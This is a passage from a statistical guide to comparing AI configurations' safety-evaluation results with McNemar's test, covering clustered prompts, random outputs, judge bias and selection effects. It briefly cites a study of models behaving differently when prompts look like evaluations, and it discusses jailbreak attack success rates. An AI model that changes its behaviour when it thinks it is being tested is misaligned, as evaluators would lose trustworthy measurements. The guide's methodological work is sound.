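Ignoring the grouping would also produce many more false positives. With 40 requests in 10 wordings and two equally safe configurations, the ordinary test at the 5% level would give a significant result about 24% of the time.

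The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. Kotawala estimated it for nine pairs of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The median was 0.001, but one pair had a correlation of 0.036 because the gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, even that small correlation gave a design effect of 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

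Whether to apply such a correction depends on the target population. If the 14 subjects are a sample of the many that users might ask about, the analysis should treat subject as a grouping. If they are all the subjects of interest, in the right proportions, then a gap confined to a few of them is part of the average, and the correction is too severe. A safety team faces the same choice with categories of harm.

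### Near-duplicates in safety prompt sets

Many of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench are near-duplicates. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of prompts and counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the prompts were duplicated. At 0.85, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85.

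These percentages alone do not determine the design effect, which also depends on group sizes and on how similar the difference scores are within each group. Still, an analyst who treats AdvBench as 520 independent prompts is almost certainly overstating the evidence.

In *FUSE*, a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much redundant prompts reduced the effective sample size. They found that 38 of their 200 harmful queries were redundant, all of them questions about laboratory protocols from one source. They concluded that the set had 162 effective queries and that an interval ignoring the repetition would be too narrow by a factor of 1.11.

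That factor is too small if near-duplicates really do produce the same result. The largest groups contain 12, 9 and 7 queries, and an average over all 200 gives those groups extra weight. With perfect correlation inside each group, the effective number is 200² divided by the sum of the squared group sizes, 486, which comes to 82. The interval would then be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The published factor fits a correlation of about 0.16. (When groups differ in size, m in the design effect should be the sum of squared sizes divided by n, not the simple average.)

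Some prompt sets have no record of which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), then fits a statistical model in which the prompts in a group share one probability of success. This is a reasonable fallback, but prompts with similar meanings need not have similar outcomes, so a known template or source is a better basis for grouping.

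### Clustered versions of the test

Statisticians call such groups clusters, and they have adapted McNemar's test to them. The version by Eliasziw and Donner (1991) divides McNemar's statistic by an estimated design effect, much as the worked example does. Durkalski and colleagues (2003) avoid estimating a correlation by working with the total for each cluster. If request k has n_k wordings, of which b_k are unsafe only under the old configuration and c_k only under the new one, the statistic is

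[Σ (b_k − c_k)/n_k]² / Σ [(b_k − c_k)/n_k]²

with both sums running over the requests. It has the same approximate distribution as McNemar's statistic and reduces to it when every request has a single wording. The R Project distributes a package, clust.bin.pair, that computes both clustered tests alongside the ordinary one.

In *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013) used the Durkalski version to check whether relatives can answer for patients with a rapidly fatal cancer. They asked 33 pairs of patients and relatives the same questions on five topics. Every family gave several answers per topic, so the ordinary test would have understated the standard error. Only the answers on smoking history differed significantly (statistic = 5.57, p = 0.02).

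Suppose that four of the 40 requests account for five old-only failures each. The other 12 old-only failures and the 12 new-only failures fall on 24 different requests, one on each. The totals are still b = 32 and c = 12. Because all the requests have ten wordings, n_k cancels, and the statistic for this test is 20²/(4 × 5² + 24) = 400/124 = 3.23, with a p-value of 0.07. The net improvement of 20 prompts comes from better behaviour on four requests, which is much weaker evidence than improvement on 20 unrelated requests.

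Clustered standard errors give an interval as well as a test. Miller's formula for paired data subtracts the overall average from each difference score, adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. For these 40 requests, the standard error is 2.7 points instead of 1.6, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.2 to 10.2 points.

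A third remedy is to resample whole requests. The analyst draws 40 requests with replacement from the original 40, keeps all ten wordings and both responses for each, and recalculates the difference in unsafe rates. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses this method to recheck McNemar results that had pooled four models' answers to the same prompts. One comparison had discordant counts of 86 and 6, for a net gain of 80, and resampling whole prompts gave an interval from 62 to 99. An imbalance that large can easily remain significant when answers to the same prompt are somewhat correlated.

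The right unit to resample depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. *SameFact* (2026), a safety benchmark built from matched pairs of prompts, resamples the pairs for its main intervals, then repeats the analysis with its 43 template families as the clusters. It also leaves out each family in turn, which can show whether a result depends on one template.

### Too few clusters

All these methods become unreliable when there are few clusters, however many prompts each contains. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors and cluster resampling then tend to understate the uncertainty, and that evaluation sets often draw on only 2 to 10 sources. Small-sample corrections help, but they can use only the sources in the set.

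Rare outcomes make this problem worse. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, using 20 items with 84 responses each. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, but resampling whole items gave 0.18. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because the estimate had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, and it attributes the 0.18 to a few resamples with almost no harmful responses. That explanation is plausible, but 20 items are too few to show which p-value is more accurate.

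Adding requests is usually better than adding wordings. With the correlation of 0.2, doubling the set by writing 20 wordings of each of the 40 requests instead of ten would raise the effective number of prompts only from 143 to 167, and adding more wordings could never raise it past 200. Doubling the set with 40 new requests in ten wordings each would raise it to 286.

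## Random outputs, number of attempts and judge errors

Even when a team draws 400 unrelated prompts at random, chance affects every label, because the model's output is partly random and the judge can make mistakes. A single label is therefore a noisy measurement of how likely the configuration is to respond unsafely to that prompt.

### One response per prompt

For a given prompt, let p be the probability that the old configuration responds unsafely and q the same probability for the new one. If each configuration generates one fresh response, independently of the other, then

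probability that only the old one is unsafe = p(1 − q)

probability that only the new one is unsafe = q(1 − p)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p − q. Averaged over the population, P_b − P_c is therefore the difference between the two average unsafe rates. This holds however random the responses are, and McNemar's test remains valid.

The randomness does cost power. When p is larger than q,

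p(1 − q) = (p − q) + q(1 − p)

The first term is the real improvement. The second equals the probability of a discordant pair in the opposite direction, so noise adds the same expected number of pairs to b and c. On average, this increases b + c without changing b − c, which makes the same improvement harder to detect.

The 400-prompt table, with 28 shared failures, b = 32 and c = 12, could easily have come from the following mixture of prompts:

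| Prompts | Old unsafe probability | New unsafe probability | Expected shared failures | Expected b | Expected c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 298 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **400** | | | **27.4** | **32.6** | **12.6** |

Here the new configuration has fixed 20 prompts completely and changed nothing else. If the 60 unpredictable prompts had given the same result every time, the discordant pairs would have split 20 to 0, with a p-value of 0.000002 instead of 0.004.

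### Flips between identical configurations

A developer might report the discordant pairs as 32 fixed prompts and 12 regressions. With the mixture above, about 13 of the 32 apparent fixes and all of the apparent regressions would be due to chance, and a second run would produce a different list. The same table could come from two configurations whose outputs never vary between runs, with 32 real fixes and 12 real regressions. With only one response per prompt, the developer cannot tell which case applies.

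Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Gains* how misleading such lists can be. They studied whether language models improve when trained on their own output, a field where researchers increasingly count the individual problems a model gains and loses. As a control, they ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems. The second run lost 9 problems that the first had solved and gained 6. These differences could be mistaken for changes in ability, but the model was the same in both runs. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.61, correctly finding no evidence of an overall change.

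Each evaluation also sampled 128 answers per problem, and these samples show how little the individual flips meant. The model's success rate was 89.8% both times on one "lost" problem and fell from 13.3% to 2.3% on one "gained" problem. In a larger set of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model solved them about half the time, the unchanged model lost 120 and gained 100 (McNemar p = 0.18).

These flips occurred at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word and should give the same answer every time. But a server processes many requests together, and the makeup of each batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers and so how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues sent the 200 problems twice with 64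 requests in progress at a time, and 16 verdicts changed. When they sent one request at a time, 4 changed. Batching therefore explains most of the flips. A team that uses a hosted model cannot remove them all by spacing out its own requests, but it can run a configuration against itself to see how many to expect.

### How often safety labels flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Across the five runs at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did.

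These figures overstate how often two runs would disagree in a McNemar table, because a prompt counts as unstable if even one run in 20 differs. Three labels also allow more disagreement than two. The average share of unstable prompts fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as full compliance, and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal. Instability also varied by topic. In one model, 89% of prompts about copyrighted material were highly unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

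The judge causes some of the flips. Larsen found 154 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 had produced exactly the same text five times at temperature zero. On nine of them, the judge still gave the identical responses different labels.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) measured this kind of inconsistency in 11 language models that they asked to pick the safer of two responses. On a rerun at temperature zero, the least consistent judge changed 5.7% of its verdicts. Most of the changes cancelled out, so no judge's overall win rates moved by more than 0.6 points.

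Flips do not always cancel when the two runs differ in a technical setting. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the responses of small open-weight models to the same prompts at different batch sizes. Across 15 models, the share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39%. Of these changes, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. Pure noise would have split them about evenly. The counts pool several experiments and the scoring was automatic, so the imbalance is not a clean test result. It is still a reason to treat batch size as part of the configuration and keep it the same in both runs, unless the team wants to compare batching itself.

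Automatic scoring was a large source of apparent flips. Kadadekar reviewed 63 flagged changes from the first experiment by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Many of the others were refusals in different words. In a follow-up on 55 flagged cases, 22 labels changed under the standard software and none changed with calculation routines that give the same result at any batch size.

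### Ten responses to each prompt

Generating several responses per prompt reduces the noise but complicates the analysis. Suppose each configuration responds ten times to each of the 400 prompts. If an analyst matches the responses into 4,000 pairs and runs McNemar's test on them, the result can depend on how the responses were matched, which is arbitrary. For example, pairing the old configuration's first response with the new one's second would leave b − c unchanged but could change b + c, and therefore the p-value.

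A more serious problem is that all ten pairs for a prompt share the same p and q. For the mixture of prompts above, the variance of one difference score is 0.1105. Of this, 0.0475 comes from real differences between prompts and 0.063 from randomness in the responses. Extra responses reduce only the second part. With k responses per prompt from each configuration,

variance of the estimated difference = (0.0475 + 0.063/k) / 400

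The standard error falls from 1.66 percentage points with one response per prompt to 1.16 with ten, and more responses cannot bring it below 1.09. An analyst who treated the 4,000 pairs as independent would report 0.53. The ten responses to each prompt have a correlation of 0.43 by the design-effect formula for clustered prompts, so the 4,000 pairs are worth about 820 prompts with one response each.

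This mistake can produce many false positives. Suppose the new configuration had fixed 2.5% of the prompts in the population and broken another 2.5%, with the same amount of noise. The two average unsafe rates would be equal, but a test on 4,000 supposed pairs would find a significant difference about 38% of the time.

Extra responses are much more useful when the claim covers only the 400 prompts on the list. Ten responses to each prompt would then give a standard error of 0.40 points.

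In a ten-prompt safety test by Xu and colleagues, a model's refusal rate on harmful requests appeared to fall by 10 points after self-training. They then expanded the test to 50 prompts with four responses each. Treating the 200 responses as independent gave a standard error of 3.2 to 3.5 points, but analyzing per-prompt averages gave 4.4 to 5.7. With 50 prompts, the smallest change they could detect with 80% power was about 11 points, roughly the size of the drop they were trying to check.

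Xu and colleagues repeated the test on the same stored models. For one training method, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points in the three runs, and only the second change was significant. A team that ran the test once could therefore have reported either a safety failure or no significant change, depending on chance. They conclude that any change was smaller than about 11 points, but their data don't support that limit. It is the size of change the test could detect, and the true change could be larger. The second run's confidence interval extended to a fall of almost 20 points. Adding prompts would have improved precision much more than adding responses.

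### A sign-flip test on per-prompt averages

A permutation test can use all the responses while still treating each prompt as one observation. For each prompt, the analyst calculates

d = share of old responses that are unsafe − share of new responses that are unsafe

If the old configuration gives unsafe responses to a prompt four times out of ten and the new one does so one time out of ten, the difference in unsafe rates for that prompt, d, is 0.3. The average of d over all prompts is the estimated improvement.

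Now suppose the two configurations behave identically. Swapping their names on any prompt would then make no difference, so a value of 0.3 was as likely as one of −0.3. The analyst gives every d a random sign, recalculates the average, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The two-sided p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. (The usual convention adds one to both the count and the number of repetitions, so that the p-value is never exactly zero.)

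If the differences on three prompts are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, their sum is 0.3. Six of the eight ways to assign the signs give a total at least 0.3 away from zero, so the p-value is 6/8, or 0.75.

With one response per prompt, every d is 1, −1 or 0. Changing the sign of a zero has no effect, and each nonzero d is equally likely to keep or change its sign, so the test is exactly McNemar's test. With ten responses per prompt and the mixture above, a typical p-value would be below 0.0001, compared with 0.004 for single responses. Wrongly treating the responses as 4,000 independent pairs would give a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²¹.

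The test is exact only if positive and negative values of d are equally likely at every size, and equal average rates do not guarantee this. For example, a new configuration could have the same average rate as the old one but be much safer on a few prompts and slightly less safe on many others. The test is still approximately right if many prompts contribute to the difference, but it can be unreliable if only a handful do. When the set contains several wordings of each request, the analyst should flip the signs of d for all wordings of the same request together.

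### One attempt against many

Some evaluations count a prompt as a failure if any of several responses is unsafe. This is a sensible measure of the risk from users who keep trying, but it is a different quantity from the average unsafe rate. If each attempt has probability p of an unsafe response and the k attempts are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack could succeed on any of 392 responses per prompt, while the second had only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The two rates therefore measure different things, and comparing them cannot establish which attack is more effective. A significance test would not help, because the rates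 would differ even for the same attack on the same model.

They also tested how the number of attempts interacts with the sampling settings, using 100 harmful prompts and 49 responses per prompt at each setting. The average rate of unsafe responses stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose steadily with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of producing one to a small chance. Someone who looked only at this share would conclude that raising the temperature made the model much less safe, even though the average rate barely changed at most settings.

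Testing with one attempt per prompt can rank two configurations in the opposite order from testing with many. Suppose the old configuration always gives an unsafe response on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, while the new one has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe response on every prompt. With one attempt, the new configuration has the lower unsafe rate, 2% against 5%. With 100 attempts, the new configuration gives at least one unsafe response on about 87% of prompts, while the old one still does so on only 5%.

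*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared three responses per prompt with 20 to 100, for four models and about 225 prompts. With three responses, 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure, and a few prompts accounted for most of the failures. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples systematically underestimates risk. This is true if risk means the probability of at least one failure, since a prompt with a 5% failure rate has a 14% chance of failing at least once in three responses and a 99% chance in 100. However, even a single response per prompt gives an unbiased, though imprecise, estimate of the average failure rate.

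McNemar's test can compare either quantity. For the "at least one" version, both configurations need the same number of attempts, and each prompt gets one label per configuration that covers all of that configuration's attempts.

### When the judge's errors differ

The judge can create a false difference even when both configurations receive the same prompts and the same number of attempts. Let α be a configuration's true unsafe rate. Let t be the share of its unsafe responses that the judge correctly labels unsafe, and f the share of its safe responses that the judge wrongly labels unsafe. An unsafe label can come from either group, so

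expected measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

If t and f are the same for both configurations, the expected measured difference is (t − f) times the true difference. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a real improvement of 5 points would appear as 4 points on average. These errors reduce the test's power, but two equally safe configurations still have equal expected measured rates.

This protection disappears when the error rates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Their figures imply these error rates:

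| System | t | f | Calculation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 46% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 60% |

The judge is stricter with system B. It flags a larger share of both the unsafe responses and the safe ones, so reporting its overall accuracy for each system would not reveal this difference in strictness.

A larger test set makes matters worse. The false gap of 14 points stays the same while the standard error shrinks, so McNemar's z grows with the square root of the number of prompts. If B is the old configuration, A is the new one and their labels are independent, the expected results are:

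| Prompts | Expected b | Expected c | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 18 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 130 | 74 | 0.00009 |
| 1,600 | 518 | 294 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The p-value correctly indicates that the labels differ between the two configurations, but it is not valid evidence about their safety.

When unsafe responses are rare, small differences in the judge's false positive rate, f, can greatly distort the comparison. Suppose two configurations both have a true unsafe rate of 1%, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses from each. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses from one and 3% from the other because they are phrased differently, the measured rates are 1.9% and 3.9%, and the first configuration looks about twice as safe as the second.

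There is good evidence that judges treat systems differently. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked judges which version was safer. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the one with the apology. In a more realistic test with responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses raised its win rate by up to 15 points, although with one of the 11 judges it fell by 8 points. The effect may be smaller when judges label each response safe or unsafe separately instead of choosing between two. But a new configuration that apologises more often could plausibly look safer without being safer. Judges that agreed more with human labels were not reliably more robust.

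Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case in which two judges ranked the same two models in opposite orders. The attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, and 64% and 36% under a language-model judge. The formula above implies that a judge should preserve the models' true order on average if it does better than guessing and has the same error rates on both. At least one of these judges therefore almost certainly had different error rates on the two models.

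Evaluators can check for this by having people label a random sample of each configuration's responses and estimating t and f separately for each. (They should settle the judge's instructions before seeing the comparison.) Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For both systems in the example, this gives 0.30/0.60 = 50%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of t and f. If people had checked 100 safe responses from each system, the standard error of f would be about 4 percentage points for A and 5 for B, and running more prompts through the judge would not reduce it.

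## Keeping the prompts that one configuration failed

Randomness in the labels doesn't invalidate McNemar's test as long as the team keeps every prompt it sampled, whatever the label. But teams often run the old configuration on a large pool of prompts, keep only the ones that produced an unsafe response, and use them to judge the new configuration. OpenAI built its challenging evaluations in a broadly similar way, around cases its existing models handled badly. With such a set, the test can give a tiny p-value even if the two configurations are equally safe across the whole pool.

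The argument has four premises:

1. On many prompts, a configuration is unsafe only some of the time, and two configurations usually have different weak spots.
2. The prompts that the old configuration failed therefore include too many on which it was unlucky, and usually too many on which it is weaker than the new one.
3. A team that keeps only these prompts throws away prompts on which the old configuration was safe and the new one would be unsafe.
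4. McNemar's p-value assumes that, if the configurations are equally safe, each discordant pair is as likely to count against the old one as against the new one.

A test set of only the prompts that the old configuration failed can violate this last assumption, either by chance alone or because the configurations really differ. Rerunning the old configuration fixes the problem only if chance alone caused it.

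### Selection on chance failures

Suppose the two configurations are identical and the pool has 2,000 prompts. Each configuration has a 0.8 probability of responding unsafely to 100 of the prompts, a 0.2 probability for another 400, and zero for the other 1,500. Each should give about 80 + 80 = 160 unsafe responses, a rate of 8%.

The team runs the old configuration once and keeps the 160 prompts it failed, about 80 from each group. To save money, it reuses those labels and runs only the new configuration, which should be unsafe on 80 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 80 of the 160 prompts. The unsafe rate is then 100% for the old configuration and 50% for the new one, with b = 80 and c = 0. The exact p-value is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴, even though the two configurations are identical.

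| Prompts and labels | Old unsafe rate | New unsafe rate | Expected b | Expected c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 prompts | 8% | 8% | 80 | 80 |
| The 160 old failures, old labels reused | 100% | 50% | 80 | 0 |
| The same 160, both configurations run afresh | 50% | 50% | 26 | 26 |

The full pool also contains about 80 prompts on which only the new configuration would be unsafe. The team discarded these before running the new configuration because the old one was safe on them. With reused labels, c is therefore always zero, and the table cannot show any regressions.

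A new configuration can easily pass such a comparison even if it is less safe than the old one. Suppose its probabilities of an unsafe response are 0.9 and 0.3 on the prompts where the old configuration's were 0.8 and 0.2. Its overall unsafe rate is then 10.5%, compared with 8% for the old one. On the 160 kept prompts, it should be unsafe 96 times, so the unsafe rate appears to fall from 100% to 60%, with b = 64 and c = 0. The table would be the same even if the new configuration also became unsafe on all of the other 1,500 prompts.

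The error can occur even with a small test set. With 12 kept failures, the expected value of b is 6, and a 6–0 split is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.03).

### Regression to the mean

The fall from 100% to 50% is an example of regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result on a noisy measurement tend to look less extreme when measured again. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that tall parents have children shorter than themselves on average, and short parents have taller ones. It also warns that, without an equivalent comparison group, people can easily mistake regression to the mean for the benefit of a health programme.

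Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, criticises psychologists who select participants for a low score on a test of awareness and then examine their scores on another task. In a simulation with 200 participants, the two scores correlated at 0.28. The quarter of participants with the lowest awareness scores averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean for awareness, but only 0.34 below the mean for the other task. When both scores are expressed in standard deviations from the mean, the expected second score is the first multiplied by the correlation.

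The same rule gives the 50% in the example. Two runs of this configuration on the pool have a correlation of 0.457. The selected prompts start at 100%, which is 92 points above the average of 8%, and the expected distance on a second run is 0.457 × 92, or 42 points. That puts the rate at 50%. For two identical configurations, the general formula is

expected rate on a second run = average of p² / average of p

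where p is each prompt's unsafe probability and both averages cover the whole pool. The result is 100% only if every p is 0 or 1, so that nothing depends on chance. A stricter entry rule reduces the problem without removing it. If the team kept only prompts that the old configuration failed twice in a row, the identical new configuration would still be unsafe on just 68% of them.

Regression to the mean can also make a change look harmful. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed a benchmark of "skills", folders of instructions that coding agents can load. They had up to three runs with skills and three without for each combination of agent and task. When they selected combinations in which the agent without skills had passed at least 80% of the time, skills appeared to lower the pass rate by 16.1 points. On runs not used for the selection, the fall was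 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.0 to a rise of 3.1. In 58% of all combinations, the agent without skills had failed every run, so skills could not have made the result worse.

Zhang and Long also checked how much false improvement reusing results can produce. They scored a rule that loads skills only where the agent's pass rate without them was below 80%. On the runs that had guided those decisions, the rule seemed to add 2.9 points over always loading skills. They then shuffled the "with skills" and "without skills" labels within each combination, which removes any real effect, and the apparent gain averaged 4.5 points. On held-out runs, it was 0.1.

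Some effects found through selection are more than regression to the mean, and fresh runs can show which ones. Zhang and Long picked combinations because skills had appeared to hurt in them. On held-out runs, the average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, but the interval for the remaining loss excluded zero.

Medical regulators ask for the equivalent of fresh runs when a trial recruits patients an existing drug has failed to help. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on trial design describes a study of arthritis patients who had not responded to the painkiller celecoxib. Researchers randomly assigned them to either a similar drug, rofecoxib, or celecoxib again. Both groups improved considerably, with no difference between them. If the researchers had given everyone rofecoxib, they would have wrongly concluded that it worked where celecoxib had failed.

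The old configuration of an AI system is usually easy to run again. When both configurations are run afresh on the example's 160 prompts, each has an expected failure rate of 50%, and discordant pairs are equally likely to favor either one. That rate is far above the pool's 8% because the selected prompts are unusually risky, but the comparison is fair.

### Selection on specific weaknesses

Rerunning does not help when the configurations fail on different prompts. Suppose a pool has 1,000 role-play prompts and 1,000 direct requests. The old configuration has an unsafe probability of 0.4 on the role-play prompts and 0.1 on the direct requests, and the new configuration has these probabilities reversed. Both configurations have an overall unsafe rate of 25%.

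The team collects the old configuration's failures, about 400 role-play prompts and 100 direct requests, and this time runs both configurations afresh. The expected results are:

old: 400 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.1 = 170 unsafe, or 34%

new: 400 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.4 = 80 unsafe, or 16%

b = 400 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 150

c = 400 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 60

McNemar's z is 90/√210, or about 6.2, and the p-value is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The old configuration's failure rate is 34% instead of 100%, so the chance failures are gone. The remaining 18-point gap comes from the mix of prompts. Role-play prompts made up half of the pool but make up 80% of the selected set, and the new configuration really does fail less often on them.

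If the team had collected the new configuration's failures instead, the set would contain 100 role-play prompts and 400 direct requests. The figures would swap, and the old configuration would look safer, by 16% to 34%. Two equally careful experiments would give opposite results, both highly significant.

Real model updates show a similar pattern. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Cacioli then identified the questions on which accuracy had changed by more than the noise in ten runs would explain. Of the questions the old model had mostly got wrong, 163 improved and none deteriorated, while of those it had mostly got right, none improved and 105 deteriorated. Testing only the old model's failures would therefore have shown a large gain, and testing only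 its successes would have shown a large loss.

Part of this pattern arises because accuracy can hardly fall on a question that a model almost always gets wrong. Some regression to the mean also remains, because Cacioli sorted the questions by the same ten runs that supplied the old accuracy. But chance is unlikely to be the main explanation. Among the questions that Cacioli counted as changed, the median change was 50 percentage points, and the direction varied by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology and got worse in physics, as you would expect if the two models had different weaknesses.

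### When selection leaves the test valid

Selection is harmless to McNemar's test if the two kinds of discordant pair are equally likely to stay in the set. To see why, let s_b be the probability that the team keeps a prompt on which only the old configuration is unsafe, and s_c the same probability for a prompt on which only the new one is. From a pool of n prompts, the expected counts after selection are

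b: n × P_b × s_b

c: n × P_c × s_c

Under the null hypothesis P_b equals P_c, so the two expected counts are equal exactly when s_b = s_c. The kept discordant pairs then still behave like tosses of a fair coin. (As before, this requires prompts to be independent, and the decision on one prompt must not depend on the results for others.)

One-sided selection uses only one configuration's results. If the team keeps only the prompts that the old configuration failed and reuses the labels, s_b is 1 and s_c is 0. In the 400-prompt table with b = 32 and c = 12, this leaves 60 prompts with b = 32 and c = 0, and the p-value drops from 0.004 to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

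Symmetric selection, which treats the two configurations alike, preserves the test but not the size of the difference in the original population. For example, a team could keep every prompt on which at least one configuration was unsafe, which makes both probabilities equal to 1. This would leave 72 prompts in the same table, with b and c still 32 and 12 and the p-value still 0.004. But the unsafe rates would rise from 15% and 10% to 83% and 56%, so the improvement would look like 28 percentage points instead of 5.

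*Comparison of a guaiac and an immunochemical faecal occult blood test* is a medical example of symmetric selection. It compares two screening tests for bowel cancer in 20,322 people who took both. Only the 1,615 people with at least one positive result were due for a colonoscopy, which shows whether there is a lesion. Some of them never had one, but the share who did was almost the same in the two discordant groups, at 84.9% of those positive only on the guaiac test and 84.6% of those positive only on the immunochemical test. The researchers could therefore estimate the ratio of the two tests' detection rates, but they could not estimate either rate directly because nobody examined the people with two negative results.

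### Rerunning both configurations after selection

When the team reruns both configurations, the equal-probability condition applies to the discordant pairs from the new runs. Rerunning the whole pool of role-play prompts and direct requests would give 420 discordant pairs of each kind. The set of old failures includes only 150 of one kind and 60 of the other, so s_b is 36% and s_c is 14%.

Let p and q be the old and new unsafe probabilities for a prompt, and w the probability that the selection rule keeps it. After fresh runs,

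expected b − expected c = sum of w × (p − q) over the pool

If the configurations have equal overall rates, the plain sum of p − q is zero. The weighted sum is also zero only if w, the chance of keeping a prompt, is uncorrelated with p − q, which measures which configuration is more dangerous on that prompt and by how much. This is always true when p equals q on every prompt, so rerunning was enough for the two identical configurations.

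Treating both configurations alike does not guarantee this condition. For example, a pool might contain 1,000 prompts on which the old configuration has an unsafe probability of 0.3 and the new one 0.4, and another 1,000 on which the probabilities are 0.1 and 0. Both overall rates are 20%. If the team keeps every prompt on which at least one configuration was unsafe, it keeps about 680. With the original labels, b and c are both expected to be 280, and the test is valid. With fresh runs, the old configuration would be unsafe on 27% of the kept prompts and the new one on 34%, with expected counts of 114 and 162 and a z of −2.9. Rerunning creates this false difference because the kept set contains too many prompts of the first kind.

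One-sided selection can also favour the old configuration. If the team kept only the prompts in this pool that the old configuration failed and ran both configurations on them again, the old one would have an unsafe rate of 25% and the new one 30%. When the configurations are equally safe overall, the comparison favours the new one if its unsafe probabilities vary no more from prompt to prompt than the old one's, but it can favour the old one if they vary more.

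Some developers add prompts that the old configuration passed, so that regressions can appear. *GRASP (2026)*, a method that lets AI agents improve their own library of skills, tests each proposed change on a set with up to half its places for tasks the agent previously failed and up to half for tasks it previously passed. It reruns the current library on the same set to get a fresh baseline. It accepts a change only if the fixes outnumber the regressions and the regressions stay within a limit. This is a sensible way to catch side effects while developing an agent.

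An even split of failures and passes still gives a biased comparison for the whole pool unless the two were equally common there. In the pool of role-play prompts and direct requests, the old configuration has 500 failures and 1,500 passes. A team that keeps all the failures and a random 500 of the passes gets about 600 role-play prompts and 400 direct requests. On fresh runs, the old configuration would be unsafe on 28% of these and the new one on 22%. The expected number of prompts on which only the old configuration is unsafe is 240, against 180 for the new one. This gives a z of 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.003, even though the two configurations have the same unsafe rate on the whole pool. Because the team knows that it kept a third of the passes, it could correct the imbalance by giving each kept pass three times the weight of a failure.

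### A filter based on the baseline's consistency

Kübler and colleagues propose a filter that also uses only the old configuration's results, but removes its consistent passes as well as its consistent failures. They ran the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in the output, to find the questions unlikely to become discordant. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 questions, and they suggest removing these before testing compressed versions of the model.

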